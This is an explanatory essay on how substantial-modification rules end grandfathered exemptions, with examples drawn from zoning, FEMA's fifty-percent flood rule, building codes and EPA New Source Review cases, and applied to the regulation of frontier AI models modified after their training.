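# Substantial Modification Rules: When a Change Ends a Grandfathered Exemption, from Power Plants to Frontier AI Models

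## Grandfather clauses and the parts of a rule that ends them

A grandfather clause lets things that already exist stay under an old rule while new things must meet a stricter one. The name comes from the American South, where in the decades around 1900 several states made literacy a condition of voting but exempted men who had been able to vote before Black men gained that right, along with those men's descendants. The Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's version in *Guinn v. United States* (1915). Such clauses are now common in regulation. In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, Stavins (2005) found them in American law on air, water, hazardous waste, workplace safety, consumer products and buildings. Some exempt existing things from the new standard entirely, while others hold them to a milder one.

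A grandfathered system is a plant, building, device, aircraft type or AI model with such an exemption. Full regulation means the duties a new system of the same kind would have to meet.

Some exemptions never end. *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber 2011) gives the example of a lawnmower in the United States, which its buyer can run for as long as it works, however strict the emission standards for later lawnmowers become. Other exemptions end on a set date. Owners of older underground storage tanks had until 22 December 1998 to upgrade or close them. Legislators can also make an exemption end when a specified event occurs, most often a change to the exempt thing itself. The owner may keep the old system as it is, but after a large enough change, called a substantial modification, the law treats all or part of it as new.

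An exemption that ends on a set date leaves less to argue about than one that ends when a particular event occurs. Tying the end to an event gives the owner some control over the timing, which makes the bargain easier to strike. Huber points out that this control also gives owners the incentive and the opportunity to postpone the event forever.

### Nonconforming uses

Zoning is the simplest case. A town council divides the town into districts and permits only certain uses in each. Suppose it makes a street residential when there is already a lawful bar on the corner. Lawyers call the bar a nonconforming use, which *Non-Conforming Users*, a Pace Law School guide to New York practice, defines as a use that lawfully existed before the ordinance that now prohibits it.

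Councils could have ordered existing businesses to close when new zoning rules prohibited them, but they feared that courts would treat the orders as confiscation, and they wanted the public to accept zoning. Buying the owners out would have cost far too much, according to a paper from the municipal lawyers' association, IMLA (2020). So councils let the old uses continue but banned them from expanding, expecting that a business unable to grow or rebuild would eventually close. New York's courts have described their attitude to these uses as "grudging tolerance".

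A typical ordinance provides that a nonconforming use "may not be enlarged or expanded", without further detail. *Rick's Cafe Experiences Growing Pains* (Owens 2013) applies that wording to a bar owner's three plans: an addition to the building, more seats within the existing walls, and an extensive renovation of the fixtures. The addition looks like an enlargement on any reading, but the wording is much less clear about the seats and the fixtures.

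Courts have had to fill such gaps case by case. In New York decisions collected in a Pace Law School guide, a restaurant could not put an awning over its courtyard, because more customers would then gather there, and a beauty parlour could not add a body-toning business. But a gravel mine could move its digging to another part of the same parcel, because the owner's roads and structures already showed an intention to use all of it. The guide suggests that the mine owner's larger investment may explain the difference. Ordinary repairs are normally allowed everywhere, but what counts as repair is largely up to the building inspector, and a generous inspector can keep a nonconforming use going for years.

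### Why exempt old things, and why stop

Owners rely on the law as it stands when they build. When Congress exempted existing plants from new air pollution controls in 1977, the argument was that a sudden change would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment (Hsu 2006). The reliance argument has force, but its limits are unclear. Huber notes that, taken to its extreme, it would permit no legal change at all, and that nobody can say why it should protect a firm that has built a factory but not one that has drawn up the plans. Protecting reliance also rewards owners who don't try to anticipate stricter standards. American courts have given reliance limited weight. In one sample Huber cites, owners won 9.8 percent of their claims that a regulation had in effect taken their property.

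The money already spent on an existing plant is a sunk cost, and adding equipment to that plant usually costs more than designing it into a new one. Huber asks readers to imagine a law requiring every car on the road to meet the newest emission standard by next January. Stavins accepts that exempting old plants often saves money in the short term, but objects that the cost comparison leaves out how the exemption affects owners' later decisions.

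Grandfather clauses also make a new rule easier to pass. Existing owners know what the rule would cost them and can organise against it, while most of the people who will build future plants don't yet know that they will. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, told an audience in 2016 that the exemption serves partly to win over the owners of existing plants, or at least "to blunt the opposition" (Harvey 2016). These owners may even gain from the stricter rule, because it raises costs for new competitors.

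Reliance and sunk costs justify less than owners tend to claim. A firm that bought a boiler under the old law relied on that law for that boiler, but it has spent nothing on a replacement. If the exemption has no limit, the firm can replace the burner one year and the tank another, until every part is new and the boiler is still exempt. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them.

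Congress seems to have expected the exemptions for old coal plants to end when the plants closed. *Billboards and Big Utilities* (Varadarajan, 2003), which compares zoning with air pollution law, reports that legislators in 1970 assumed the plants would close after thirty or forty years, as such plants typically had. Many stayed open longer. In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), a federal appeals court read the exemptions narrowly so that the plants' status would not become a "perpetual immunity".

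Modification is also a practical time to end an exemption. The plant is already shut down and opened up, so new controls cost less to install than at any other time in its life. Zoning offers an alternative called amortization, which gives the owner of a nonconforming use a fixed period to recover the investment before the use must end. Varadarajan proposed amortization for power plants because restrictions on alteration had failed to remove either the old plants or the nonconforming uses.

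### The six parts of a modification rule

Drafters of a rule that ends a grandfathered exemption must decide six things: what is exempted, the baseline, the trigger, how successive changes count, the exceptions and the consequence. In a hypothetical example, a town limits soot emissions from boilers from 1 January 2030 but exempts boilers already in service. A laundry has an exempt boiler with a heat output of 500 kilowatts.

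A grandfather clause has to define what is exempt, which here could be the boiler or the laundry. If it is the laundry, the owner can replace the boiler and stay exempt. The town chooses the boiler. Real cases depend on this choice more often than one might expect. When fire destroyed most of one apartment building in a pair run as a single business, New York courts measured the damage against the whole business, found that it came to less than half, and let the owner rebuild.

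The baseline is the earlier state against which the town measures a change. Here it is the boiler's output on the cut-off date, 500 kilowatts. The town could instead have used the output just before each change, and the choice between the two matters a great deal.

The trigger is the measured quantity or described event that makes a change a substantial modification. The town picks an increase in output of more than 20 percent, so the line falls at 600 kilowatts. This is an effect trigger, which measures what the changed system does. An input trigger measures what went into the change, such as money. Berkeley, California, used one in a 1987 ordinance that required energy and water improvements in homes undergoing renovations worth $50,000 or more. The ordinance also required the improvements when a home was sold. Inputs are generally easier to count, but the cost of a change may not reflect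 how much it does.

The effect of a threshold depends on the baseline and on how changes are counted. Suppose the laundry adds 60 kilowatts in 2031 and another 60 in 2033. Each addition is 12 percent of the 500-kilowatt baseline, which is below the trigger. If the town aggregates the additions, they count as one change of 24 percent, and the exemption ends. If the town ignores past changes and measures each new one against the current output, the second addition is 60 on 560, or 10.7 percent, and the exemption survives. Under that method, the owner could raise the boiler's output by 19 percent four times, from 500 to just over 1,000 kilowatts, without reaching the trigger.

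Exceptions exclude some changes from the rule. Nearly every rule has one for routine repair, and the Environmental Protection Agency explained that without it, replacing a single leaky pipe would count as a modification under American air pollution law. A safety exception preserves the exemption when a change is meant to make the system safer. Suppose the laundry's burner develops a dangerous fault, and the only replacements on sale would push the output past 600 kilowatts. Without a safety exception, the owner would lose the exemption by replacing the burner, and so would have a reason to leave the faulty one in place.

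The last part of the rule is the consequence. The town may require the whole boiler to meet the soot limit, apply the limit only to soot from the added capacity, or order the boiler out of service. Owners will spend more to stay just below the trigger when the consequence is harsher.

### What an AI model is, and how developers change one

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights. A program breaks the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and combines them with the weights in a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions to produce the next token of the reply. The layout of that sequence is called the model's architecture. Nearly everything the model can do depends on the values of its weights, and large models have hundreds of billions of them or more.

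A training program sets those values automatically. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest training run, the weights start random. The program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

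All later training is called post-training. Fine-tuning uses much the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running the finished model, which does not change the weights. Developers can still often improve results at inference by letting the model write out its reasoning at length before it answers, or by connecting it to tools such as a web browser.

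The usual measure of training effort is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. (It counts an amount of work; the similar-looking FLOP/s measures a computer's speed.) Passing one token through a model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training also has to work backwards through the model to find out how each weight should shift, which takes about four more. Hence the standard estimate:

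training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the estimate counts only the weights used. Training a model with 100 billion weights, all in use, on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹, a hundred-thousandth as much. Reinforcement learning also takes compute to generate all the attempts, at roughly two operations per weight for each token.

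### Tiered licences and the models that already exist

Frontier AI models are the most capable models of their time. Under a tiered licence, a government would sort models into classes by the harm they could do and put heavier duties on the higher classes. A developer might only have to register a model in the lowest class. For a model in a middle class, it might have to test for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and report the results. For a model in the highest class, it might need permission before training or release, and strong security around the weights. The government could sort models by training FLOP, test results or both.

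When such a law took effect, many models in its upper classes would already be in use, and businesses would have built products on them. Some developers would have published their models' weights and could not recall the copies other people had downloaded. A duty to get permission before training cannot apply to a model that is already trained. The legislature could impose the duties that can still apply to these models, exempt the models permanently, or exempt them until someone substantially modifies them.

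Developers commonly make a new model by training an old one further. If a law covers models "trained after" a certain date, somebody has to decide whether a base model from before that date that has since had a year of reinforcement learning is old or new, even if the statute doesn't address the question. European and American legislators have already written provisions on modified models, but older fields of law have far more experience drawing such a line, most of it with equipment such as boilers.

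Changes to an AI model are easier to make and harder to detect than changes to a boiler. Enlarging a laundry's boiler takes parts, fitters and some days without steam, and the owner does it perhaps once in ten years. Neighbours can see the work being done, and an inspector can read the boiler's output off its plate. A developer can fine-tune a model every week, for a tiny fraction of what pre-training cost. The new file is the same size as the old one and can be offered under the same name on the same website, while the unmodified version remains stored and ready for use. If the weights are public, anyone who can rent enough computing power can modify the model, and the original developer may never find out. Some gains in ability come from inference alone and leave the weights unchanged.

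## Cost triggers: the fifty-percent rules for flood zones and existing buildings

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the National Flood Insurance Program, which sells flood insurance to American property owners only where local governments adopt and enforce minimum building rules for flood-prone land. FEMA maps that land and calculates the base flood elevation, the height water would reach in a flood with a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. A new house in the mapped zone must have its lowest floor at or above that height.

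Buildings older than a community's first flood map are exempt from its flood-zone building rules. Most of their builders did not know enough about the hazard to plan for it, according to FEMA's *Factors to Consider and Illustrations of Substantial Improvement* (2013), so the floors of these buildings are often below the expected flood level. Any work on a later building, large or small, must leave it compliant with the rules.

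The exemption ends when work on the building costs at least half of what the building is worth. The Code of Federal Regulations defines two triggers. A substantial improvement is any reconstruction, addition or other improvement that costs 50 percent or more of the structure's market value before the work starts. Substantial damage is damage "of any origin" that would cost 50 percent or more of the pre-damage value to repair, so a kitchen fire can count as well as a hurricane. Repairing only part of the damage doesn't avoid the rule, because the test uses the cost of full repair whether or not the owner can afford it.

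### Working out the ratio

FEMA's *Making Substantial Improvement and Substantial Damage Determinations* (2013), a chapter of the desk reference that local officials use, lists what counts towards the cost. Officials count materials, labour, demolition, sales tax, the contractor's overhead and profit, and the cost of meeting any other code that the work triggers, such as wheelchair access. They also count fitted cabinets and built-in appliances, but can leave out plug-in appliances, architects' plans, permit fees, the clearing of mud and rubbish, and outdoor items such as fences and swimming pools. There are also exclusions for correcting certain safety violations and for historic buildings.

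Owners who do the work themselves must still count their hours at the going wage, and donated timber counts at its normal price. Otherwise, identical repairs to two houses could exceed the fifty-percent threshold for one and not the other, just because one owner had unpaid help or donated materials.

The other number is the market value of the structure alone. It leaves out the land, any business income and whatever the location adds to the price, so an old cottage on an expensive beachfront plot may have a very low value for this purpose. FEMA's regulations don't define market value, and the desk reference accepts several ways of estimating it:

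- a licensed appraiser's valuation, which FEMA considers the most accurate;
- the property tax assessment, adjusted towards market value;
- the cost of building the same thing new, minus depreciation;
- an estimate by an experienced local official, for use when the other methods are impractical.

These methods can give different values, because a tax assessment can be many years old and many states deliberately set assessments at a fraction of market value.

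FEMA's *Substantial Damage Quick Guide* makes community officials responsible for deciding whether a building is substantially damaged. They may not simply adopt an insurance adjuster's figure, since a claim payment may not cover every repair the building needs. An owner who disagrees with the result has to provide better cost estimates or a professional appraisal. Lee County's *Here's information YOU need to know about the "50% Rule"* tells owners in south-west Florida that they may challenge the county's valuation with one from their own state-licensed appraiser. An official who thinks an appraisal is too high can ask for another.

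Suppose the structure is worth $200,000. The owner plans $90,000 of renovation, then adds a $15,000 bathroom to the same job.

| Cost of work | Value of structure | Ratio | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | $200,000 | 45% | Survives |
| $105,000 | $200,000 | 52.5% | Ends |
| $105,000 | $250,000 | 42% | Survives |

In the last row, an appraiser has valued the same structure at $250,000, with no change to the house, the work or the river. Any valuation above $210,000, 5 percent more than the first one, would preserve the exemption. If the owner put off the bathroom and applied for a separate permit for it, the result would depend on whether the community has a look-back period, over which officials add up the costs of repeated works.

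### What the owner must then do

Crossing the fifty-percent threshold brings the whole building under the rules for new construction, which usually means raising a house with a low floor. The contractor can detach the house from its foundation and lift it onto a taller one. If an upper storey is already high enough, the owner can use the ground floor only for parking and storage. The builder can also leave the old slab in place, remove the roof, extend the walls upwards and lay a new floor above flood level.

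Besides raising the floor, the owner of a house must eliminate any basement below the flood height, usually by filling it in. The owner must also raise heating equipment and wiring or replace them with components that keep water out. On coasts exposed to waves of three feet or more, the height requirement applies to the underside of the lowest horizontal structural member, so the floor itself must be higher still. FEMA lets owners of shops and offices make the building watertight instead of raising it, but only outside these wave zones.

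The owner in the example therefore has to do all of this because of a bathroom. The rule requires none of it until the cost reaches 50 percent. Some communities use a slightly different threshold. Pinellas County's *Substantial Damage & Storm Permits* states that the Florida county applies the test at 49 percent.

### Lee County after Hurricane Ian

Hurricane Ian struck Lee County in September 2022. When FEMA staff visited the following March, county staff said they checked for substantial damage only if an owner asked when applying for a permit. FEMA objected in a letter to the county manager, *Floodplain Management Post-Disaster Visit* (2023), that not all owners apply for the permits they need. It also estimated from insurance and disaster-aid claims that as many as 6,240 homes in unincorporated Lee County might have been substantially damaged.

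FEMA asked for permit records several times over the following months. At the end of March 2024, it told the county and four of its municipalities that they would lose their flood insurance discount, which rewards communities that do more than the minimum. About 125,000 policyholders stood to pay an average of roughly $370 more a year, according to Frank's (2024) calculation from FEMA data in *FEMA stuns Florida with pricey hurricane penalty*. FEMA's regional administrator told WLRN (2024) that his team had found "a lot of unpermitted work, lack of documentation".

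Local officials were furious. The county attorney said that nobody had warned them the discount was in danger, although FEMA's letters had mentioned losing it, and objected that they had no right of appeal. In a statement in the Cape Coral Breeze (2024), the city complained that FEMA had acted without documented evidence of violations. But an assistant county manager conceded at a public meeting that inspectors going house to house had not at first assessed substantial damage. Later, he said, the county did so "if a resident wanted us to do it" or when someone applied for a permit, which left out anyone who rebuilt without one.

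FEMA then softened its position. The Miami Herald reported that meetings between the two sides had uncovered "miscommunications", and in July FEMA let the communities keep their discounts until at least November, according to WGCU (2024), the local public broadcaster. In August FEMA's *Potential probation from the National Flood Insurance Program* (2024) warned insurers that all five communities might go on probation, but only the town of Fort Myers Beach did. FEMA's letter to the town (2024) imposed a $50 surcharge on every policy from 18 November 2024 and withdrew the discount from April 2025. FEMA lifted the probation a year later and soon afterwards restored the town's rating, according to WGCU's *Return of Class 5 flood insurance rating was a surprise* (2025).

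The 6,240 figure is an estimate from claims. The published exchanges show that for months the county was not routinely applying the test, but they don't show how many of those homes crossed 50 percent or how many owners wrongly avoided having to elevate. County officials had little reason to hurry, since finding substantial damage meant telling people who had just lost much of their home that they could not simply repair it. FEMA's penalties affected every policyholder in the community, including any who had raised their houses as the rule required.

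### Estimates close to the line

Frank also reports that owners and communities have avoided the rule by keeping damage estimates under 50 percent, though he doesn't say how often. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether estimates bunch just below the line, and the federal government has had little data for one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined FEMA's data on these assessments from January 2008 to July 2019. It found that FEMA generally did not collect or analyse the results, according to HSToday's *GAO Review Finds Challenges with National Flood Insurance Program*. FEMA agreed to ensure that communities collected the data and expected to finish the work by the end of 2021.

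Owners' challenges to valuations probably push results below 50 percent even when everybody is honest. An owner whose ratio comes out at 52 percent has good reason to pay for an appraisal, but an owner at 48 percent has none, and neighbours are unlikely to hire an appraiser to argue that someone else's house is worth less. Mistakes against owners are therefore corrected more often than mistakes in their favour. As a partial remedy, FEMA's desk reference allows officials to require a professional appraisal when a rough post-disaster estimate comes close to 50 percent.

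Lee County values storm repairs at pre-storm prices. This is defensible because a shortage of roofers after a hurricane raises prices without making a house more damaged. But some houses that fall below the fifty-percent threshold at pre-storm prices would exceed it at the prices their owners actually pay.

### Area and strength in the building code

Outside flood zones, many American states and cities regulate renovation through the International Existing Building Code, a model code published by the International Code Council (ICC) that they can adopt and amend. One of its compliance routes sorts alterations into three levels by how much of the building they affect. According to the City of Seattle's *2018 Seattle Existing Building Code* (2018), a Level 1 alteration reconfigures no space, a Level 2 alteration reconfigures up to half of the building's area, and a Level 3 alteration reconfigures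 more than half.

At Level 1, the owner mostly has to make sure the new materials meet the code. At Level 2, the owner may also have to improve exits and fire protection in the area under renovation, and at Level 3 some of those improvements extend beyond that area. A project that barely crosses into a higher level therefore costs its owner less than the bathroom did in the flood example. The flood rule still applies in full. The Washington Administrative Code's *Alteration-Level 3* (2023) combines the two tests by classifying a project as Level 3 if it covers more than half the building's area or meets the threshold for substantial improvement or damage.

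Floor area can be disputed, just as market value can. In a case put to BOAF, the association of Florida's building officials, an owner planned to gut a building, leaving only the interior wall studs and the load-bearing parts. One method of measurement counted 300 square feet for new walls, 100 for electrical conduits, 600 for plumbing lines and 800 for ductwork. The total of 1,800 square feet was less than half the building, so the project could avoid Level 3 despite the gutting.

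The code also has structural tests, which are effect triggers. In recent editions, a building has substantial structural damage if, for example, the walls and frames that resist wind and earthquakes have lost more than 33 percent of their sideways strength on any storey. The owner must then have an engineer evaluate the building, and must strengthen it if it falls short of the standard the code sets for such cases. With less damage, the owner may generally restore the structure to its earlier condition. Another test applies if an alteration adds more than 5 percent to the weight that a beam or column has to carry. That member must then meet the standard for new buildings, though the rest of the structure need not. These quantities bear directly on whether the building will stand up, but calculating them takes far more skill than adding up the cost of the work.

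### Half the price of a new plant

American air pollution law also has a fifty-percent rule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets emission limits for new industrial facilities, and under a 1975 regulation an existing facility becomes subject to them once its owner has "reconstructed" it. The regulation, published online as eCFR's *Reconstruction*, counts a facility as reconstructed if the new components cost more than 50 percent of what a comparable, entirely new facility would cost and it is technologically and economically feasible for the facility to meet the limits. A narrower rule for chemical plants, also titled *Reconstruction* in the eCFR, excludes pump seals, nuts and bolts and other frequently replaced parts from both costs.

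An owner whose project exceeds the 50 percent figure must notify the EPA 60 days before work begins, or as soon as practicable, and the agency has 30 days to decide after receiving the information it needs. It considers the cost ratio, how long the facility will last after the work compared with a new one, how much the replaced components contribute to its emissions, and what limits the project places on compliance. The EPA thus uses the ratio to select projects for review and then exercises judgement. Officials applying the flood rule have much less discretion, because once they have settled the two dollar figures, they only need to divide one by the other.

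FEMA also compares the cost of the work with the market value of the old building, while the EPA compares it with the price of a new facility. Suppose an old furnace would sell for $1 million and a new one would cost $4 million. FEMA's method would end the exemption at $500,000 of work, while the EPA's could preserve it up to $2 million. A building's market value falls as it wears out, so FEMA's method lets the owner do less and less work before the exemption ends. Bay County, Florida, cautions that FEMA has a separate "50% Rule" for disaster grants to public bodies, which compares repair costs with the cost of replacement.

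A cost ratio for AI models would also have to compare spending with either the model's market value or the cost of replacing it. Both would probably fall fast, because better models reduce demand for an old one and improvements in hardware and methods make an equivalent cheaper to train. The same spending on a modification would then become more likely every year to end the exemption.

### What cost says about risk

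Cost is convenient to measure. Building departments already ask permit applicants to state the value of the proposed work, so they have one of the two figures they need. Cost also puts a roof and a row of windows in the same unit, and owners can do the calculation before committing to any work. Even so, *Substantial Improvement/Damage* (2013), a FEMA course text for local officials, says that the rule "can be difficult to administer". It also gives a good reason for the rule, which is that a local programme can reduce flood damage to existing buildings only when they are being substantially improved or repaired.

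That argument is about timing, and cost suits it fairly well, because someone who spends half the value of a house on it expects to keep it for many more years. The ratio is a much worse guide to how dangerous the building is. Two neighbouring houses, one worth $120,000 and the other $600,000, might each have a floor four feet below the flood height and need $70,000 of repairs after the same flood. The ratio is 58 percent for the first house and 12 percent for the second, so only the owner of the cheaper house, who is probably less able to pay, has to elevate it, while the other house remains as exposed to flooding as before.

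The purpose of the work also makes little difference. A $110,000 kitchen ends the exemption of a $200,000 house without letting in any more water, although it does leave more property exposed to flood damage, which matters to an insurer. FEMA even counts the cost of raising a house to a level still below the base flood elevation. If an owner can afford to raise the floor by only two feet when the rule for new houses would require four, the house is safer, but the full cost of raising it still counts towards the 50 percent.

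The EPA's reconstruction rule has the same weakness, which its third factor only partly corrects. The rule applies "irrespective of any change in emission rate", so a factory owner who replaces most of a plant and cuts its pollution can still lose the exemption. A new burner costing 5 percent of the price of a new plant might let the old one run harder and pollute far more without triggering the cost test. The EPA relies on a separate test, based on emissions, for changes like that.

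## Effect triggers: emissions increases under New Source Review

The EPA's emissions test is part of New Source Review, a permit programme that Congress created in 1977. A company must get a permit before it constructs a large source of air pollution, such as a power station or a steelworks. In places with clean air, the requirement covers construction that began after 7 August 1977, so plants already running on that date were exempt. But Congress defined construction to include modification, so an old plant needs a permit when its owner modifies it.

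Congress took New Source Review's definition of modification from the Clean Air Act of 1970. It covers "any physical change in, or change in the method of operation of," a plant that increases its emissions of any air pollutant or adds a new one. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, confirmed in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that a modification requires both a change and a resulting increase in emissions. Under EPA regulations, an exempt power station that runs for more hours to meet rising demand has not made a change, unless a permit had forbidden the extra hours. Rebuilding half a plant is a change, but it is not a modification if the plant's emissions stay level.

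Only large plants face the full programme. In areas that meet federal air quality standards, the threshold is 100 tons of a pollutant a year for certain listed industries and 250 tons for the rest, according to the EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026). An owner who modifies a plant in such an area must use the best available control technology, which regulators determine case by case, taking cost into account. Where the air does not meet a standard, the plant must achieve the lowest achievable emission rate, which is the strictest limit that any state has set for that kind of plant or that any such plant has met in practice. The owner must also secure reductions at other plants that more than offset the increase.

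These duties apply to the pollutants that increased and the equipment that changed, so a company that modifies one boiler does not have to modernise its whole site. Under the flood rule, by contrast, a homeowner who crosses the fifty-percent threshold has to raise the entire house.

### Measuring the increase

Read literally, the statute's reference to an increase in "any" pollutant would cover an extra pound of soot. In *Alabama Power*, the 1979 case in which it also read the exemptions narrowly, the D.C. Circuit allowed the EPA to disregard trivial increases. The agency then set a threshold for a significant increase in each pollutant, including 40 tons a year for sulfur dioxide, 40 for nitrogen oxides and 100 for carbon monoxide.

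The calculation has two steps. At step one, the owner works out what the project itself would do:

increase from the project = projected annual emissions − baseline annual emissions

If the result is below the threshold, the project needs no permit under the main programme. Otherwise, at step two, the owner adds in the plant's other emissions increases and decreases over about five years. The project is a major modification only if this net increase is also significant. The D.C. Circuit's 2026 decision lets owners count a project's own reductions at step one as well, so the amount of work they may describe as one project matters a good deal.

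The projected figure is the highest annual emissions the owner expects in the five years after the plant restarts, or in the ten years after for some projects that add capacity. The owner can leave out any increase that the old equipment could have handled and that is unrelated to the project, such as emissions from extra output to meet rising demand.

Before 2002, the baseline was normally the average emissions over the two years just before the change. Rules the EPA issued that year let factory owners choose any 24 consecutive months from the previous ten years. Power station owners can choose from the previous five. The EPA reasoned that output follows the business cycle, so a factory modified during a recession would otherwise have an unusually low baseline. The D.C. Circuit upheld the ten-year period in 2005.

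Suppose a plant emitted an average of 850 tons of sulfur dioxide a year over the last two years. It averaged 900 tons in its two busiest years of the last five, and 1,000 tons in its two busiest years of the last ten. The owner plans a project that would bring emissions to 1,020 tons a year.

| Baseline | Average | After the project | Increase | Significant at 40 tons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two years | 850 tons | 1,020 tons | 170 tons | Yes |
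| Any two of the last five (power station) | 900 tons | 1,020 tons | 120 tons | Yes |
| Any two of the last ten (factory) | 1,000 tons | 1,020 tons | 20 tons | No |

A factory owner can therefore go ahead without a permit, although emissions will rise 170 tons above their recent level. The owner must subtract any baseline emissions that broke the law at the time and adjust the baseline for legal limits that have tightened since. But a factory that has become less busy still has up to ten years to return to its old emissions.

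### Repairs that are not routine

The EPA's regulations exclude "routine maintenance, repair and replacement" from the meaning of a physical change, but for decades they did not define that phrase. Owners of old power plants had an interest in a broad reading, since almost every part of a boiler eventually wears out and replacing it could then count as routine.

The leading case is *Wisconsin Electric Power Co. v. Reilly*, a 1990 Seventh Circuit decision usually called WEPCO. The company had five coal-fired units at Port Washington that had started up between 1935 and 1950. Several had cracks in their steam drums, the vessels that separate steam from boiling water. The company planned to replace drums, air heaters and other major parts so that the units could run until about 2010 instead of closing in the 1990s. It argued that the work was routine because the new parts would do the same job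 as the old ones.

The EPA weighed the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. The company wanted to replace major components at great expense, to add years to the life of units it had expected to retire. Power stations did not often do this. The Seventh Circuit agreed with the EPA that the work was not routine. It observed that nobody had found a comparable project at any other power station, and that the company's reading would open "vistas of indefinite immunity" from the law.

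The company won on the other half of the test, the emissions increase. The EPA had calculated the increase by comparing the plant's past emissions with what the renovated units could emit if they ran continuously all year. The court rejected this method because the units had never run that way and there was no evidence that they would. The EPA later allowed power plants to compare past emissions with a realistic projection, and in 2002 it extended that method to other industries.

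Because the factors have no fixed weights, an owner has little certainty in advance about whether a project counts as routine. In 1999 the EPA began suing utilities over work they had done years earlier, and the parties disagreed about what "frequency" meant. A utility may replace a given set of boiler tubes only once or twice in the life of a unit, but such replacements are common across the industry. The companies argued that this made the work routine, while the EPA looked mainly at how often it happened at an individual unit. Some federal trial courts agreed with the companies and others with the EPA.

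In 2003 the EPA tried to settle which replacements were routine by setting a cost limit. Under its new rule, replacing a component with an equivalent one would count as routine if the work cost no more than 20 percent of the price of replacing the entire process unit, and the unit kept its basic design and stayed within its existing emission limits. If a new generating unit would cost $800 million, the owner could spend up to $160 million on such a replacement, and five of these projects would cost as much as a new unit. Each could go ahead without New Source Review, even if it caused a large increase in emissions.

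States and environmental organisations challenged the rule, and the D.C. Circuit suspended it before it took effect, then struck it down in *New York v. EPA* (2006). The EPA had argued that "physical change" was ambiguous and that the agency could decide which changes were big enough to count. The court held that the word "any" in the phrase "any physical change" ruled this out. The EPA could ignore trivial increases in emissions, but it could not exempt a change that caused a significant increase just because the work was cheap relative to the plant.

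The decision followed the statute's wording closely, but it struck down the 20 percent rule, which owners could have applied before starting work with little more than a contractor's quote and an estimate of the unit's replacement cost. After 2006, owners and regulators went back to weighing the WEPCO factors.

### Running longer at the same hourly rate

Between 1988 and 2000, Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, carried out 29 projects to replace or redesign worn tube assemblies in its coal-fired boilers. Operators have to shut a boiler down to repair leaking tubes, so the new tubes meant the units could run for more hours, although they emitted no more per hour than before. The government sued in 2000, claiming that Duke should have obtained permits.

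Duke replied that its emissions had not increased, because the hourly rate was the same. It had a respectable legal argument, since the EPA already used hourly emissions to identify modifications under an older programme of emission standards for new plants, and Congress had used the same definition of modification for both programmes. The federal appeals court in Richmond accepted that the EPA had to interpret the definition the same way in both.

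The Supreme Court disagreed in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007). It held that an agency may interpret the same term differently in two programmes with different purposes, and that the regulations for New Source Review clearly measured emissions by the year. A hypothetical unit that emits half a ton of sulfur dioxide an hour shows how much the choice between hourly and annual measurement matters.

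| | Before new tubes | After new tubes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions per hour | 0.5 tons | 0.5 tons | None |
| Hours run per year | 6,000 | 7,500 | +1,500 |
| Emissions per year | 3,000 tons | 3,750 tons | +750 tons |

The exemption survives on the hourly measure but not on the annual one, where the increase is nearly nineteen times the 40-ton threshold. Running for 80 more hours, a little over three days, would be enough to reach that threshold.

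The annual measure seems better for this programme, since people downwind of the plant are exposed to a quarter more sulfur dioxide over the year. But under this measure, the cause of the increase matters. The extra 750 tons count if the new tubes made the extra hours possible, but not if the owner had just run the old boiler for longer. A court may have to decide years later why the plant ran as much as it did.

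A regulator of AI models would also have to choose a unit of measurement. A test score with a fixed amount of computing per question is something like an hourly rate. A developer could get much more out of the model by letting it work longer on each problem, without changing that score.

### The coke plant on Zug Island

*United States v. EES Coke Battery* concerned the removal of a permit limit. EES Coke, a subsidiary of the Michigan utility DTE Energy, heats coal in 85 ovens on Zug Island, beside Detroit, to make coke for the steel industry. The process gives off coke oven gas, which produces sulfur dioxide when it burns. EES Coke can burn this gas under its own ovens, send it to other plants as fuel, or burn off the excess at a flare.

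For years EES Coke heated its ovens with a mixture of coke oven gas and blast furnace gas, and its permit limited how much coke oven gas it could burn in them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026) that the blast furnace gas was damaging the ovens. In 2013 EES Coke asked the state to lift the limit temporarily, and in June 2014 it applied to remove the limit permanently. It did its own New Source Review calculation, concluded that the change was not a major modification, and received the permit that November.

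The EES Coke plant emitted over 3,200 tons of sulfur dioxide in 2018, compared with a baseline of under 2,100 tons, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Orders EES Coke Battery to Comply with Clean Air Act*. The increase of more than 1,100 tons was over 27 times the threshold, in an area that already failed the federal standard for sulfur dioxide. The EPA issued a notice of violation in 2020, and the government sued in 2022. In August 2025, the court found EES Coke liable for making a major modification without the required permit.

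The tonnage at Zug Island also depends on how much gas EES Coke sells. The district court noted that the company's sales contracts directly affect how much the plant burns. When another factory burns the gas, that factory emits the sulfur dioxide instead. An effect trigger counts only the effects within the boundary the regulator has drawn.

A trial in September 2025 dealt with the remedy and with DTE's own liability. Under *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a Supreme Court case about hazardous waste, a parent company is liable if it runs a subsidiary's polluting facility itself, but not merely for owning and supervising the subsidiary. The law firm Sidley's summary, *Parent Company Liability Under the Clean Air Act*, treats the DTE ruling as the first to apply this standard to a plant under the Clean Air Act.

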